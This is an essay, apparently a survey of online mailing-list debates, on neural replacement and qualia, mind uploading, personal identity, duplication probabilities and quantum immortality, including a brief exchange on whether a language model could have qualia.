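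When asked whether replacing a brain would be no more of a problem than replacing any other body part, Papaioannou said it would be more difficult but the principle was the same. In his view, you put the device in, ask the patient how he feels, observe his behaviour and run tests, and if everything is normal, you have succeeded. Weinberg replied that nobody can have a prosthetic head, "because without a head, there is no 'you' there anymore".

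Papaioannou asked how Weinberg would test whether you were still you after the procedure. He noted that someone might claim that being photographed destroys the soul, and dismiss the subject's normal behaviour and sincere denials as exactly what a soulless copy would produce. Weinberg proposed doing half the procedure and reversing it, then the other half, then the whole. Papaioannou suggested a double-blind version, in which one researcher switches an implant in and out of circuit without telling the subject, and another analyses the subject's behaviour. Weinberg wanted to transfer each hemisphere to the device in turn, and then both, with several months of ordinary life at each stage and some sham transfers. Once back in the original brain, the subject would decide whether the procedure was safe. Weinberg expected the real result to be "unconsciousness, amnesia, coma, death, trauma, and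 psychosis".

Weinberg's test is longer than Papaioannou's, but both rely on the subject's own report. If the devices were true equivalents, the subject would remember nothing wrong, whatever those months had felt like, if anything. So neither test answers Schwitzgebel's worry that a perfect mimic would deceive introspection. The tests would show only whether the devices worked, and Weinberg predicted that they wouldn't.

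Yet Weinberg was "all for" implants that repair or augment a brain. Papaioannou asked him where the limit lay. Suppose there is an implant for every part of the brain, and thousands of people have implants that pass every test. If a person does well with twelve but acts strangely after the thirteenth, Papaioannou asked, what physical law has intervened? Weinberg replied that no law need be broken. He compared the implants to tumours, the plaques of Alzheimer's disease and doses of LSD, all of which the brain tolerates up to a point. In his view, implants have no experiences, so a collection of them has none either, and a person can use them only while enough living brain remains to learn how.

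The comparisons with tumours, plaques and LSD are poor because these change what neurons do to each other, so it isn't surprising that a larger amount does more harm. An implant that passes every test makes no such change. Weinberg came closer to giving a reason when he compared the brain to New York. He argued that people adapt when a building is replaced here and there, but that nothing is functionally identical to a particular block, and a city that loses too many blocks fails. But if the problem is a block's history, a sufficiently detailed copy of its present state would also carry the effects of that history. Weinberg denied that anyone could recover experiences from behaviour in this way, but he didn't show why copying the part would require that.

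Papaioannou had meanwhile relaxed his own standard. He wrote that an engineer needs to know only approximately how a part behaves, since neurons change from moment to moment and the brain keeps working. This makes the implants easier to build, but their effects on the rest of the brain may differ slightly from those of the parts they replace. If they do, the argument doesn't guarantee that the experience will be exactly the same.

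Papaioannou told Weinberg that if the implants worked but had no experiences, the patient would behave normally while "internally and impotently" noticing that something was disappearing. Weinberg replied that people who have dementia or are falling down drunk don't watch their own decline like "some kind of detached voyeur", because not enough of them is left to do so. That is a fair answer to the picture of a helpless observer, but dementia and drink also change how people behave. Weinberg insisted that the implants would too, through glitches that became more prominent over time. He therefore never accepted a partial zombie and, like Swobe, ended up denying that the parts could be functional equivalents.

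Their last disagreement was about people blind from birth. Papaioannou thought they would see if doctors corrected their eyes and rewired the visual cortex. Weinberg thought the brain gives us access to visual experience but doesn't contain it, so he considered eye, brain and light all "absolute requirements". Dreams count against this, because people see things in them with their eyes shut. But Weinberg also said that a brain can't generate experiences it hasn't had, and most dreamers have seen before.

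### Redness as a physical quality

Allsop has a more definite theory. He holds that something in the brain physically has the quality of redness, and that the brain uses this quality to represent red things. To explain this, he describes a simplified world with three colours, in which three chemicals that neurons use to signal to one another each have a colour quality. Glutamate has redness, glycine has greenness and aspartate has whiteness. In this world, a single neuron binds the colours together, so the person is aware of them all at once. Glutamate is only a stand-in for whatever really has redness, which experimenters would have to identify. They could then establish whether your red is like my green, which Allsop calls "effing the ineffable".

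In *Do digital computers feel?* (December 2016), Allsop used a comparison gate to show what he thought was wrong with replacing neurons. Two neurons release chemicals into their synapses, or junctions, with a third, which fires only if the two chemicals are the same. (Allsop calls this an XOR gate, though an XOR gate responds when its inputs differ.) If silicon replaces one of the input neurons and represents glutamate as a positive voltage, a translating device has to supply the real glutamate that the third neuron still needs. If silicon then replaces the third neuron, another translator must turn glutamate from the remaining input neuron into a voltage. The finished gate always produces the right output, but it compares voltages, and Allsop thought that the qualities being compared were what mattered for consciousness.

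Papaioannou (2016) replied by asking whether Allsop agreed that the rest of the brain would function exactly the same. In January Papaioannou (2017) assumed for the sake of argument that the artificial neurons did eliminate redness, and asked how the subject could then fail to notice. Allsop objected that an artificial neuron detects only an "abstracted representation of glutamate". Papaioannou answered that it has to detect the real glutamate in the synapse, or it wouldn't work.

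Papaioannou next asked Allsop to think like a "simple-minded engineer" who knows nothing about consciousness and has to copy a body part using only its observable behaviour. He suggested replacing the proteins that help release neurotransmitters with tiny electric motors, and bones with titanium rods. Allsop (2017) called this way of observing "qualia blind", and said that a perfect glutamate detector would never find glutamate in rods and wires built to simulate it. That is true, but Papaioannou had already assumed it. The gate shows that different materials can do the same job, which both of them believed, but it doesn't answer Papaioannou's question about the subject.

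### Changing the lock and the key

On 14 February Papaioannou proposed a swap that used no silicon. When someone sees a strawberry, some neurons in the visual cortex release glutamate, which fits receptors on the next neuron. The receptors open channels, ions (charged atoms) flow through the cell membrane, and the change in voltage can make the neuron fire. If you replace only the glutamate with glycine, it doesn't fit the receptors and the signal stops. The signal also stops if you replace only the receptors with glycine receptors. But if you replace both, and the new receptors open the same channels, the neuron fires just when it would have fired before.

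The last condition matters because ordinary glycine receptors let in chloride ions and usually make a neuron less likely to fire, so Papaioannou's receptors would have to be specially made. With these in place, the rest of the brain works as usual, and the subject says the strawberries look as red as ever. If redness was glutamate, the subject is wrong, and Papaioannou asked how that was possible.

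Allsop replied that the example, if correct, merely ruled out glutamate. Papaioannou answered on 17 February that it ruled out every particular substance or kind of physics, and gave the general argument in five steps:

- A. The brain is a system of parts.
- B. Each part interacts with the parts next to it.
- C. If you exchange one part for another that interacts with its neighbours in the same way, the whole system will behave as it did before.
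- D. If the old part was essential for qualia, the qualia will change but the behaviour won't.
- E. Consider what it would mean if D were true.

Steps A to C are not about experience and are hard to dispute. Step D follows from them if qualia depend on the part itself and not on how it interacts. The philosophical difficulty is all in step E, which relies on the premise that people know their own qualia.

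### Can an engineer copy the comparison?

Allsop gave his fullest answer four days later in *Theoretical Breakthrough?* (2017), where he called the swap a "little trick". Suppose the binding neuron receives glutamate at one synapse and glycine at the other, and fires to signal that they are different. After Papaioannou's swap, it receives glycine at both but still signals a difference. Allsop concluded that the swap had removed the brain's ability to tell the two qualities apart. Since this ability is itself a function, the altered brain was not functionally identical to the original.

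Whether this is right depends on what the binding neuron responds to. In Papaioannou's example it responds to the ions that come through its channels. It never compared glutamate with glycine, so the swap didn't remove that ability. Allsop wanted a different kind of neuron, with its two synapses physically or chemically coupled so that it could sense whether the locks and keys matched. Papaioannou's swap would fail with such a neuron, because the neuron would stop signalling a difference and the subject might say that the strawberries had turned the colour of the leaves.

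But the coupling would then be one of the ways the part interacts with its neighbours, so a functional equivalent would have to reproduce it. An engineer might design a glycine synapse that influenced the coupling just as the glutamate synapse had. If only glutamate could do that, the engineer could replace both synapses, the coupling and the binding neuron with one device that sent the same signals to the rest of the brain. The subject would again say that strawberries and leaves look different. If the comparison had no effect on any other part, the engineer would have nothing to copy, but nobody could report its result either. Allsop can't accept that, because the ability to report the difference is part of the function that the swap is supposed to remove.

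Allsop had also suggested keeping a second, unaltered set of the three components and binding it to the set being replaced, so that the person could compare the old red with the new. The same difficulty arises, because the link between the two sets will detect no change if it carries only the usual signals, and if it responds to the chemistry, an equivalent replacement must reproduce the chemistry's effects on the link.

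Allsop had conceded that a substitute could produce "observably the same behavior" if it replaced the entire detection system at once. He seems to think that a partial swap would change what people report, while a complete one would preserve their reports but remove the redness. If the binding system includes the whole conscious mind, the complete swap produces a full zombie, not a partial one. Allsop would still have to explain why engineers couldn't make the complete swap in smaller steps, by copying each piece's effects on the rest of the binding system.

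John Clark, another member of extropy-chat, made a stronger argument that Papaioannou later put to Meeker. Clark (2017) argued that if someone's red and green were completely reversed and neither the person nor an observer could tell, there would be no difference at all.

### Magic from Zeus and Apollo

By May 2021 Papaioannou was saying that the argument didn't depend on any theory of how the brain works. If the brain ran on magic from Zeus, and different magic from Apollo could replicate its behaviour, the consciousness would be replicated too. Allsop (2021), in *Can philosophers produce scientific knowledge?*, replied that the argument did depend on a theory, because it assumed that neurons are "independent computational elements" that send each other signals, as the logic gates in a computer do. Following Steven Lehar, Allsop proposed that consciousness instead works by binding qualities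 together, like red and green Lego blocks, into a "computational standing wave". On this account, the whole system would be aware if a red block became a green one, so replacing the blocks one at a time would be impossible by definition.

Papaioannou replied that Chalmers had presented the argument in terms of neurons but that it applied to any brain process, and Resch (2021) quoted this reply in a message supporting him. Papaioannou argued that a standing wave must eventually affect the muscles, or it could make no difference to what anyone says. If something else produced that effect, the consciousness would be preserved. Allsop would have to claim that this was logically impossible, meaning that "not even a miracle could do it".

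He was right that the five steps don't mention neurons. Rafal Smigrodzki later made the same point with a brain engineered to use D-glutamate, the mirror image of the normal L-glutamate, and Papaioannou (2022) added that any black box would do if it interacted with the brain as the replaced tissue had. But the steps require parts with neighbours. If a wave extended through the whole brain, there might be no smaller piece for a surgeon to replace, and Papaioannou would have to return to replacing whole persons, where his argument is weakest.

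The gods also make the conclusion less alarming. A miracle that could blind you without your knowledge is much less disturbing than an ordinary implant that could, since a miracle could presumably deceive you about anything. Someone who believes that consciousness depends on what the brain is made of can accept this remote possibility and still trust introspection in a world without miracles.

Papaioannou acknowledged that experiments could confirm only that the copy behaved properly, and that its being conscious was "a deduction, not separately subject to experimental confirmation". His clinical test of 2012 therefore shows that an implant works, but the claim that it preserves consciousness depends on the philosophical argument. Allsop's theory is easier to falsify. Allsop (2022) predicted in *The relevance of glutamate in color experience* that as soon as anyone replaced the first "pixel"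 of redness with something else, the system would have to report the change, or it wouldn't be functioning well enough to have colour experiences. That prediction would look false if patients with implants made of all sorts of materials went on reporting normal colours. Even if such implants always failed, Papaioannou could still say that a true equivalent would have preserved the experience.

### Qualities in a computer's hardware

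In July 2025 Papaioannou tried to use Allsop's theory against him in the thread *Chat GPT easily gets qualities and can probably describes them better than I do* (Allsop, 2025), which began with Allsop's conversation with ChatGPT about redness. Papaioannou supposed, for argument's sake, that a language model "tastes" its tokens, the pieces of text it processes, and asked why a token should have one taste rather than another, or any taste at all. Allsop replied that the only relevant physical properties of a language model were the voltages in its processors, and that he couldn't imagine a voltage having a felt quality. He added that no engineer had chosen such qualities to represent information.

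Papaioannou said that this was like describing people as neurons switching on and off. Computers also contain complicated materials, such as doped semiconductors, conductors and insulators. If redness can be identical to a substance like glutamate, he asked, how did Allsop know that a language model didn't have qualia of its own, identical to components of its hardware?

This doesn't show that ChatGPT feels anything, but it is a good question to ask Allsop, and it doesn't depend on functionalism. In 2017 Allsop dismissed the question of why glutamate should feel like anything by comparing it to gravity, since we know what has gravity but not why it exists. If qualities are brute facts like this, being unable to imagine one in a voltage is no evidence that it isn't there, since most people can't imagine one in glutamate either.

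Allsop had a better reply, that chains of cause and effect aren't enough for consciousness. Allsop thought that we apprehend a patch of red and a patch of green together, directly and infallibly, and that a processor couldn't do this however fast it ran. But a person who apprehends colours infallibly can't see two patches as the same green while sincerely believing that one is red. So Allsop can't say, as Schwitzgebel can, that a perfect substitute would fool the patient, and has to maintain that no such substitute is possible.

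## Copying, uploading and personal identity

Suppose Weinberg and Allsop are wrong, and a computer emulating your brain would have the same kind of experiences you have. You might still hesitate to let a clinic scan your brain and destroy it. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, divides this worry into the questions of whether the upload would be conscious and whether it would be you. The replacement argument bears only on the first.

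Chalmers uses an imaginary twin to show that answering yes to the first question doesn't settle the second. The twin matches him molecule for molecule and has the same kind of experiences, but if someone killed Chalmers and spared the twin, Chalmers would be dead. Two beings can therefore have the same organisation without being the same person.

Chalmers gives one argument against the view that a person survives destructive uploading and one for it. In the first, a scan leaves Dave's brain intact, so a biological Dave and a digital Dave both remember his life. The digital one seems to be only a copy, and it is hard to see how destroying the biological one could turn the copy into Dave. In the second, surgeons replace 1 per cent of Dave's brain with silicon each month for 100 months. No single operation seems to kill him, so he apparently survives them all. The surgeons could then do the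 same in hours, seconds and finally an instant, which amounts to destructive uploading. Chalmers leans towards thinking that Dave survives, but would hesitate before destructive uploading himself.

Other philosophers are divided too. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers that included a question about a machine that destroys your body and builds a duplicate from new matter. Thirty-eight per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that you survive, and 31 per cent the view that you die.

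### Heartland's single instance

Papaioannou argued about survival with a poster called Heartland in the PersonalIdentity discussion group. Heartland (2010), in *2010 check-up*, held that a life exists only within a single instance, meaning one unbroken run of the processes that make up a mind. On this view, sleep doesn't end the instance but freezing the brain does, so whoever wakes after the thaw is probably someone new. Heartland disliked this conclusion and was looking for a way to avoid it, but thought that two runs of the same process must be two different lives because two identical objects are still two objects.

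Papaioannou pointed out that Heartland accepted that a person survives the gradual replacement of the matter in their brain. He asked how Heartland would argue with someone who finds it obvious that new matter means a new identity, even if the cells keep working smoothly.

Heartland replied that a mind is a process between neurons rather than matter. Heartland compared it to a browser on a computer network, which runs at a higher level than the cables and routers and keeps its identity when engineers replace them. Papaioannou answered on the critic's behalf that the process may have continued, but the original mind is dead and its successor only believes it survived the change. Heartland thought this made no sense, because if the mind is the process, the mind continues as long as the process does.

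Heartland has the stronger argument in this part of the exchange. Someone who identifies the mind with a process has a reason to worry about interruptions but not about new atoms, so the two cases aren't parallel. Chalmers also gives great weight to continuity of consciousness, and for that reason considers gradual uploading the safest kind.

But this doesn't show that an interruption is fatal. A trial that adjourns for lunch and resumes afterwards is one trial. Heartland's principle about identical objects applies only once we have counted two, so it can't settle whether an interrupted process is one thing or two. The network comparison doesn't help either because, as Papaioannou observed, a connection could switch off for a millisecond every second and users would treat it as continuous if the hardware coped.

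Heartland also claimed that a copy has no physical connection to the original and is no closer to it than a neighbour, a rock or a poem. Papaioannou rightly replied that someone has to examine the original to get the information for the copy. But he didn't think the connection mattered in itself. He would be just as happy if an exact copy of him arose by chance after his death, and he cared about the connection only because a chance copy is so unlikely.

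Papaioannou wanted to preserve the feeling of surviving. He was willing to describe himself as a series of short-lived instances, each with the illusion of having lasted, and to say that death would come when the instances stopped. Heartland objected that only the copy would enjoy the illusion, while "you'd feel precisely nothing". Heartland compared destructive uploading to a soldier dying to save his country. You would preserve your memories, as the soldier preserves something he values, but you wouldn't live to see it.

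Papaioannou compared survival to the warmth of the Sun. The Sun still feels warm to people who are surprised to learn that it is 150 million kilometres away. Similarly, he thought, people whose brain processes had stopped and restarted would still feel that they had survived, whatever anyone told them about the definition of death.

Uploaded people would probably feel that they had survived, but a copy would feel the same with the original standing next to it, so the feeling isn't evidence that the original survived. Papaioannou believed that he and Heartland agreed on the facts and differed only over definitions and how they felt about the facts. Heartland thought there was a further fact, namely whether you would experience anything after the scan.

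Papaioannou's tolerance of illusion about survival is surprising but compatible with his view that it is absurd to think someone could sincerely believe they can see and be wrong. The belief that I am seeing red is about what I am experiencing now, while the belief that I have survived since yesterday is also about another time.

### Swapping selves overnight

Papaioannou made his best argument against a further fact about personal identity on the everything-list in May 2014. Ochei (2014), in *Open Individualism and Self Interest*, asked what a selfish person should do if open individualism is true. Open individualism is the philosopher Daniel Kolak's view that there is only one person, who is everyone at all times. If a dollar would do you one unit of good and a stranger ten, and you are also the stranger, it seems you should give the dollar away even if you are selfish.

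Papaioannou asked Ochei to suppose that the two of them had swapped that morning, so that each woke up as the other, but everything else was the same. He asked what evidence, subjective or objective, could count for or against this. None could, because whoever woke in Ochei's bed would have Ochei's body, memories and character, and would feel like Ochei.

If there is a self beyond all of these, it could move from person to person every night without anyone noticing. Papaioannou concluded that if souls do migrate this way, it makes no difference. His question doesn't prove that no such self exists, but anyone who fears that uploading would leave their self behind needs to explain why they don't fear the same about going to sleep.

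The question is less of a problem for Heartland's instances, because they are physical and someone monitoring the brain could tell whether its activity had stopped. But it challenges Heartland's claim that you would feel nothing after an interruption, because nobody could tell whether the person who woke up was you or someone exactly like you.

Ochei welcomed the question, arguing that if you set aside what people experience, nothing distinguishes one experiencer from another, so swapping them is as meaningless as swapping two electrons. Ochei thought this meant either that everyone shares one self or that no self lasts from one moment to the next, and attributed the second view to the philosopher Derek Parfit. According to Chalmers, Parfit holds that what matters is having a special relation to your successors, rather than being identical to them, and that you could have this relation to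 two people at once.

Papaioannou was sympathetic to Parfit and had come to see a lasting self as an illusion, though he took care to maintain it. He admitted that to be consistent he shouldn't care about dying, since on this view he dies anyway, but he did care. Ochei's reply helped him more than this admission did: on Parfit's view, you can still object to ordinary death, which leaves no successor, and accept destructive uploading, which leaves one.

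Ochei also asked another member whether erasing your memories and then torturing your body would count as torturing you. The question is awkward for Papaioannou, who had told Heartland that losing all his memories and sense of self would be equivalent to death. He had appealed to how people feel about survival, but most people would still dread the torture, which seems to count against his view.

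Meeker preferred the common-sense view that a person continues as long as their body does, and asked whether a court should let your duplicate claim your house. Papaioannou replied that this view is common sense only because we can't duplicate ourselves, and asked what would happen to the view if teleportation were commonplace. Meeker thought people would adopt a rule that the original keeps its identity if it still exists, and that otherwise the copies might be equal heirs. Papaioannou had told Heartland something similar, that identity is a matter of definition.

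### Marchal and the level of detail

Bruno Marchal, another member of the everything-list, offered a hypothesis in the 2014 thread that you would survive, in the usual clinical sense, if a computer emulated your brain at some relevant level of detail. The "brain" includes anything else that has to be copied for you to survive. The hypothesis doesn't specify the level, which might be neurons, molecules or something finer. A patient who agrees to the operation is therefore betting both that the hypothesis is true and that the doctor has chosen the right level. Marchal believes that nobody could prove the hypothesis even after the operation, since the copy might behave exactly as the patient did even if the patient had died.

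In June 2020 Marchal described what might happen if the doctor only just missed the right level. The patient behaves normally for 15 years and then falls in love with Miss X, but would have fallen in love with Miss Y with the old brain. The patient never suspects this. Marchal said that, strictly speaking, the patient did not survive, but that the result was as good as having had different experiences in life, which change us even more.

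The new brain is not a functional equivalent by Papaioannou's strict definition, because it would respond differently to Miss X. No short clinical test would reveal the difference, and perhaps no test would, since nobody can observe how the old brain would have responded. But Papaioannou need not regard the outcome as a death. He told Heartland that we all lose some memories without any problem, and he told Weinberg that a replacement part need only behave approximately like the original.

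Marchal and Papaioannou both expect a good enough copy to preserve what matters. Marchal presents survival as a claim that could turn out to be false, whereas Papaioannou told Heartland that it was not a matter of fact. Marchal's hypothesis also requires that a computer be able to emulate the brain, while Papaioannou's functionalism doesn't.

Marchal also argues that physics emerges from computations that exist in arithmetic, and that we are all the same person behind different memories and bodies. Papaioannou's arguments for surviving as a copy don't depend on either claim. His question about swapped selves also makes it hard to say what would be different if we were all one person.

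### Counting copies

Marchal often uses an example in which a machine scans and destroys you in Helsinki and rebuilds you in both Washington and Moscow. Marchal says each copy is the same person as the traveller from Helsinki, but the copies are not the same person as each other. Each copy will find itself in only one city, so before leaving you should give each city a probability of 1/2. If every copy goes through this ten times and keeps a diary, there will be 1,024 diaries. One will list Washington ten times, but most will look like a series of coin tosses.

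Papaioannou compared copying to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome happens in some branch, though each of us has the impression of a single history. He held that the relative measure of the outcomes, the weight each copy or branch carries, translates into probabilities.

If one copy of you wakes in Washington and ten identical copies wake in Moscow, ten of your eleven successors are in Moscow. Papaioannou agreed that you should then expect to wake in Moscow with a probability of about 90 per cent. Finney (2005) then tested this idea in *Copies Count* by adding a delay. In this version, one copy wakes in each city, and after an hour a computer starts running the Moscow copy ten times over. An event, E, then happens in Moscow. Finney asked how strongly you should expect, before leaving, to experience E.

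Papaioannou answered that you must take one step at a time. You have a 50 per cent chance of waking in each city. From Moscow, you are certain to experience E, and from Washington you have no chance of doing so:

(0.5 × 1) + (0.5 × 0) = 0.5

The extra copies don't change the answer because they appear after you have arrived in one city or the other. For the same reason, Papaioannou saw no point in scheduling pleasant events for days when you have many copies and unpleasant ones for days when you have few.

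He illustrated the rule with a room where the light changes colour every ten minutes. There are 10^100 copies of you while the light is one colour, and only one while it is the other. If you don't remember arriving, you can only guess which colour is which, because you spend half your time in each. But another member, Russell Standish, pointed out that if you remember the colour when you arrived, it was almost certainly the one with 10^100 copies. Papaioannou agreed, because on arrival you might have become any of the copies.

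His rule has the odd consequence that your chance of experiencing E is about 90 per cent if the ten copies start running as you arrive in Moscow, but 50 per cent if they start an instant later. Papaioannou accepted that the timing was crucial, but to make the rule precise he would need to say how long a moment of experience lasts.

Some people reject the calculation. In 2016 a member who signed as Bruce described a theory of personal identity in which duplication creates two new people, so your chance of becoming either is zero. Papaioannou can hardly reply that one of them is you, since he considers the lasting self an illusion, but he can still use the numbers to describe what your successors will find.

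His defence of quantum immortality relies on the same rule. Quantum immortality is the idea that if many worlds exist, you will always experience surviving, because some branch always contains a living you. Critics object that you should then expect to find yourself millions of years old, yet you don't. Others reply that you have far more measure while you are young. Papaioannou addressed a different form of the objection, which treats the high measure of youth as evidence against immortality. He answered that you can't treat your current moment as a random draw from your whole life, except when considering how you first came into the world, because after that only the next moment counts.

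In November 2005 Papaioannou and Marchal discussed a coin toss that splits the world into one branch where you die instantly and another where you live. Marchal said that if his hypothesis is true, you should expect to live with a probability of 1. Papaioannou also rejected the natural answer of even odds, and his rule gives the same result as Marchal's because you have no next moment to experience in the branch where you die. The death has to be instantaneous, since you would experience the moments of a slow one.

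People who accept the many-worlds interpretation disagree about whether they should always expect to survive. O'Brien (2025), in *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality*, counts the physicist Max Tegmark among those who would. Sean Carroll, David Papineau and David Wallace think that many worlds gives you no more reason to expect survival than a single world governed by chance.

Papaioannou also considered whether making copies could keep someone alive for ever without relying on quantum branches. Papaioannou (2005), in *many worlds theory of immortality*, imagined a person on a computer network whose copies double every generation, so that there are 2^n of them in generation *n*. Each copy has a probability *k* of being lost in each generation. If at least one survives, the network restores the rest, so the person dies only if all the copies vanish together. The probability that this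 never happens is:

(1 − *k*)(1 − *k*^2)(1 − *k*^4)(1 − *k*^8)…

If *k* is 0.5, this comes to about 35 per cent. Papaioannou then let the risk vary randomly from one generation to the next and concluded that death would become certain. He reasoned that the risk could stay arbitrarily close to 1 for an arbitrarily long time, and that no later good luck could make up for it.

That conclusion is too strong. Suppose the risk to each copy in a generation is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, regardless of the risk in earlier generations. The probability of losing all the copies in generation *n* is then 1/(2^n + 1), which falls fast enough to leave the person about a 21 per cent chance of living for ever. As the copies multiply, losing them all is likely only if the risk to each is closer and closer to 1. Death is certain, however, if every generation faces the same small chance of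 a disaster that deletes every copy at once, which is a more realistic danger for copies that share a network.
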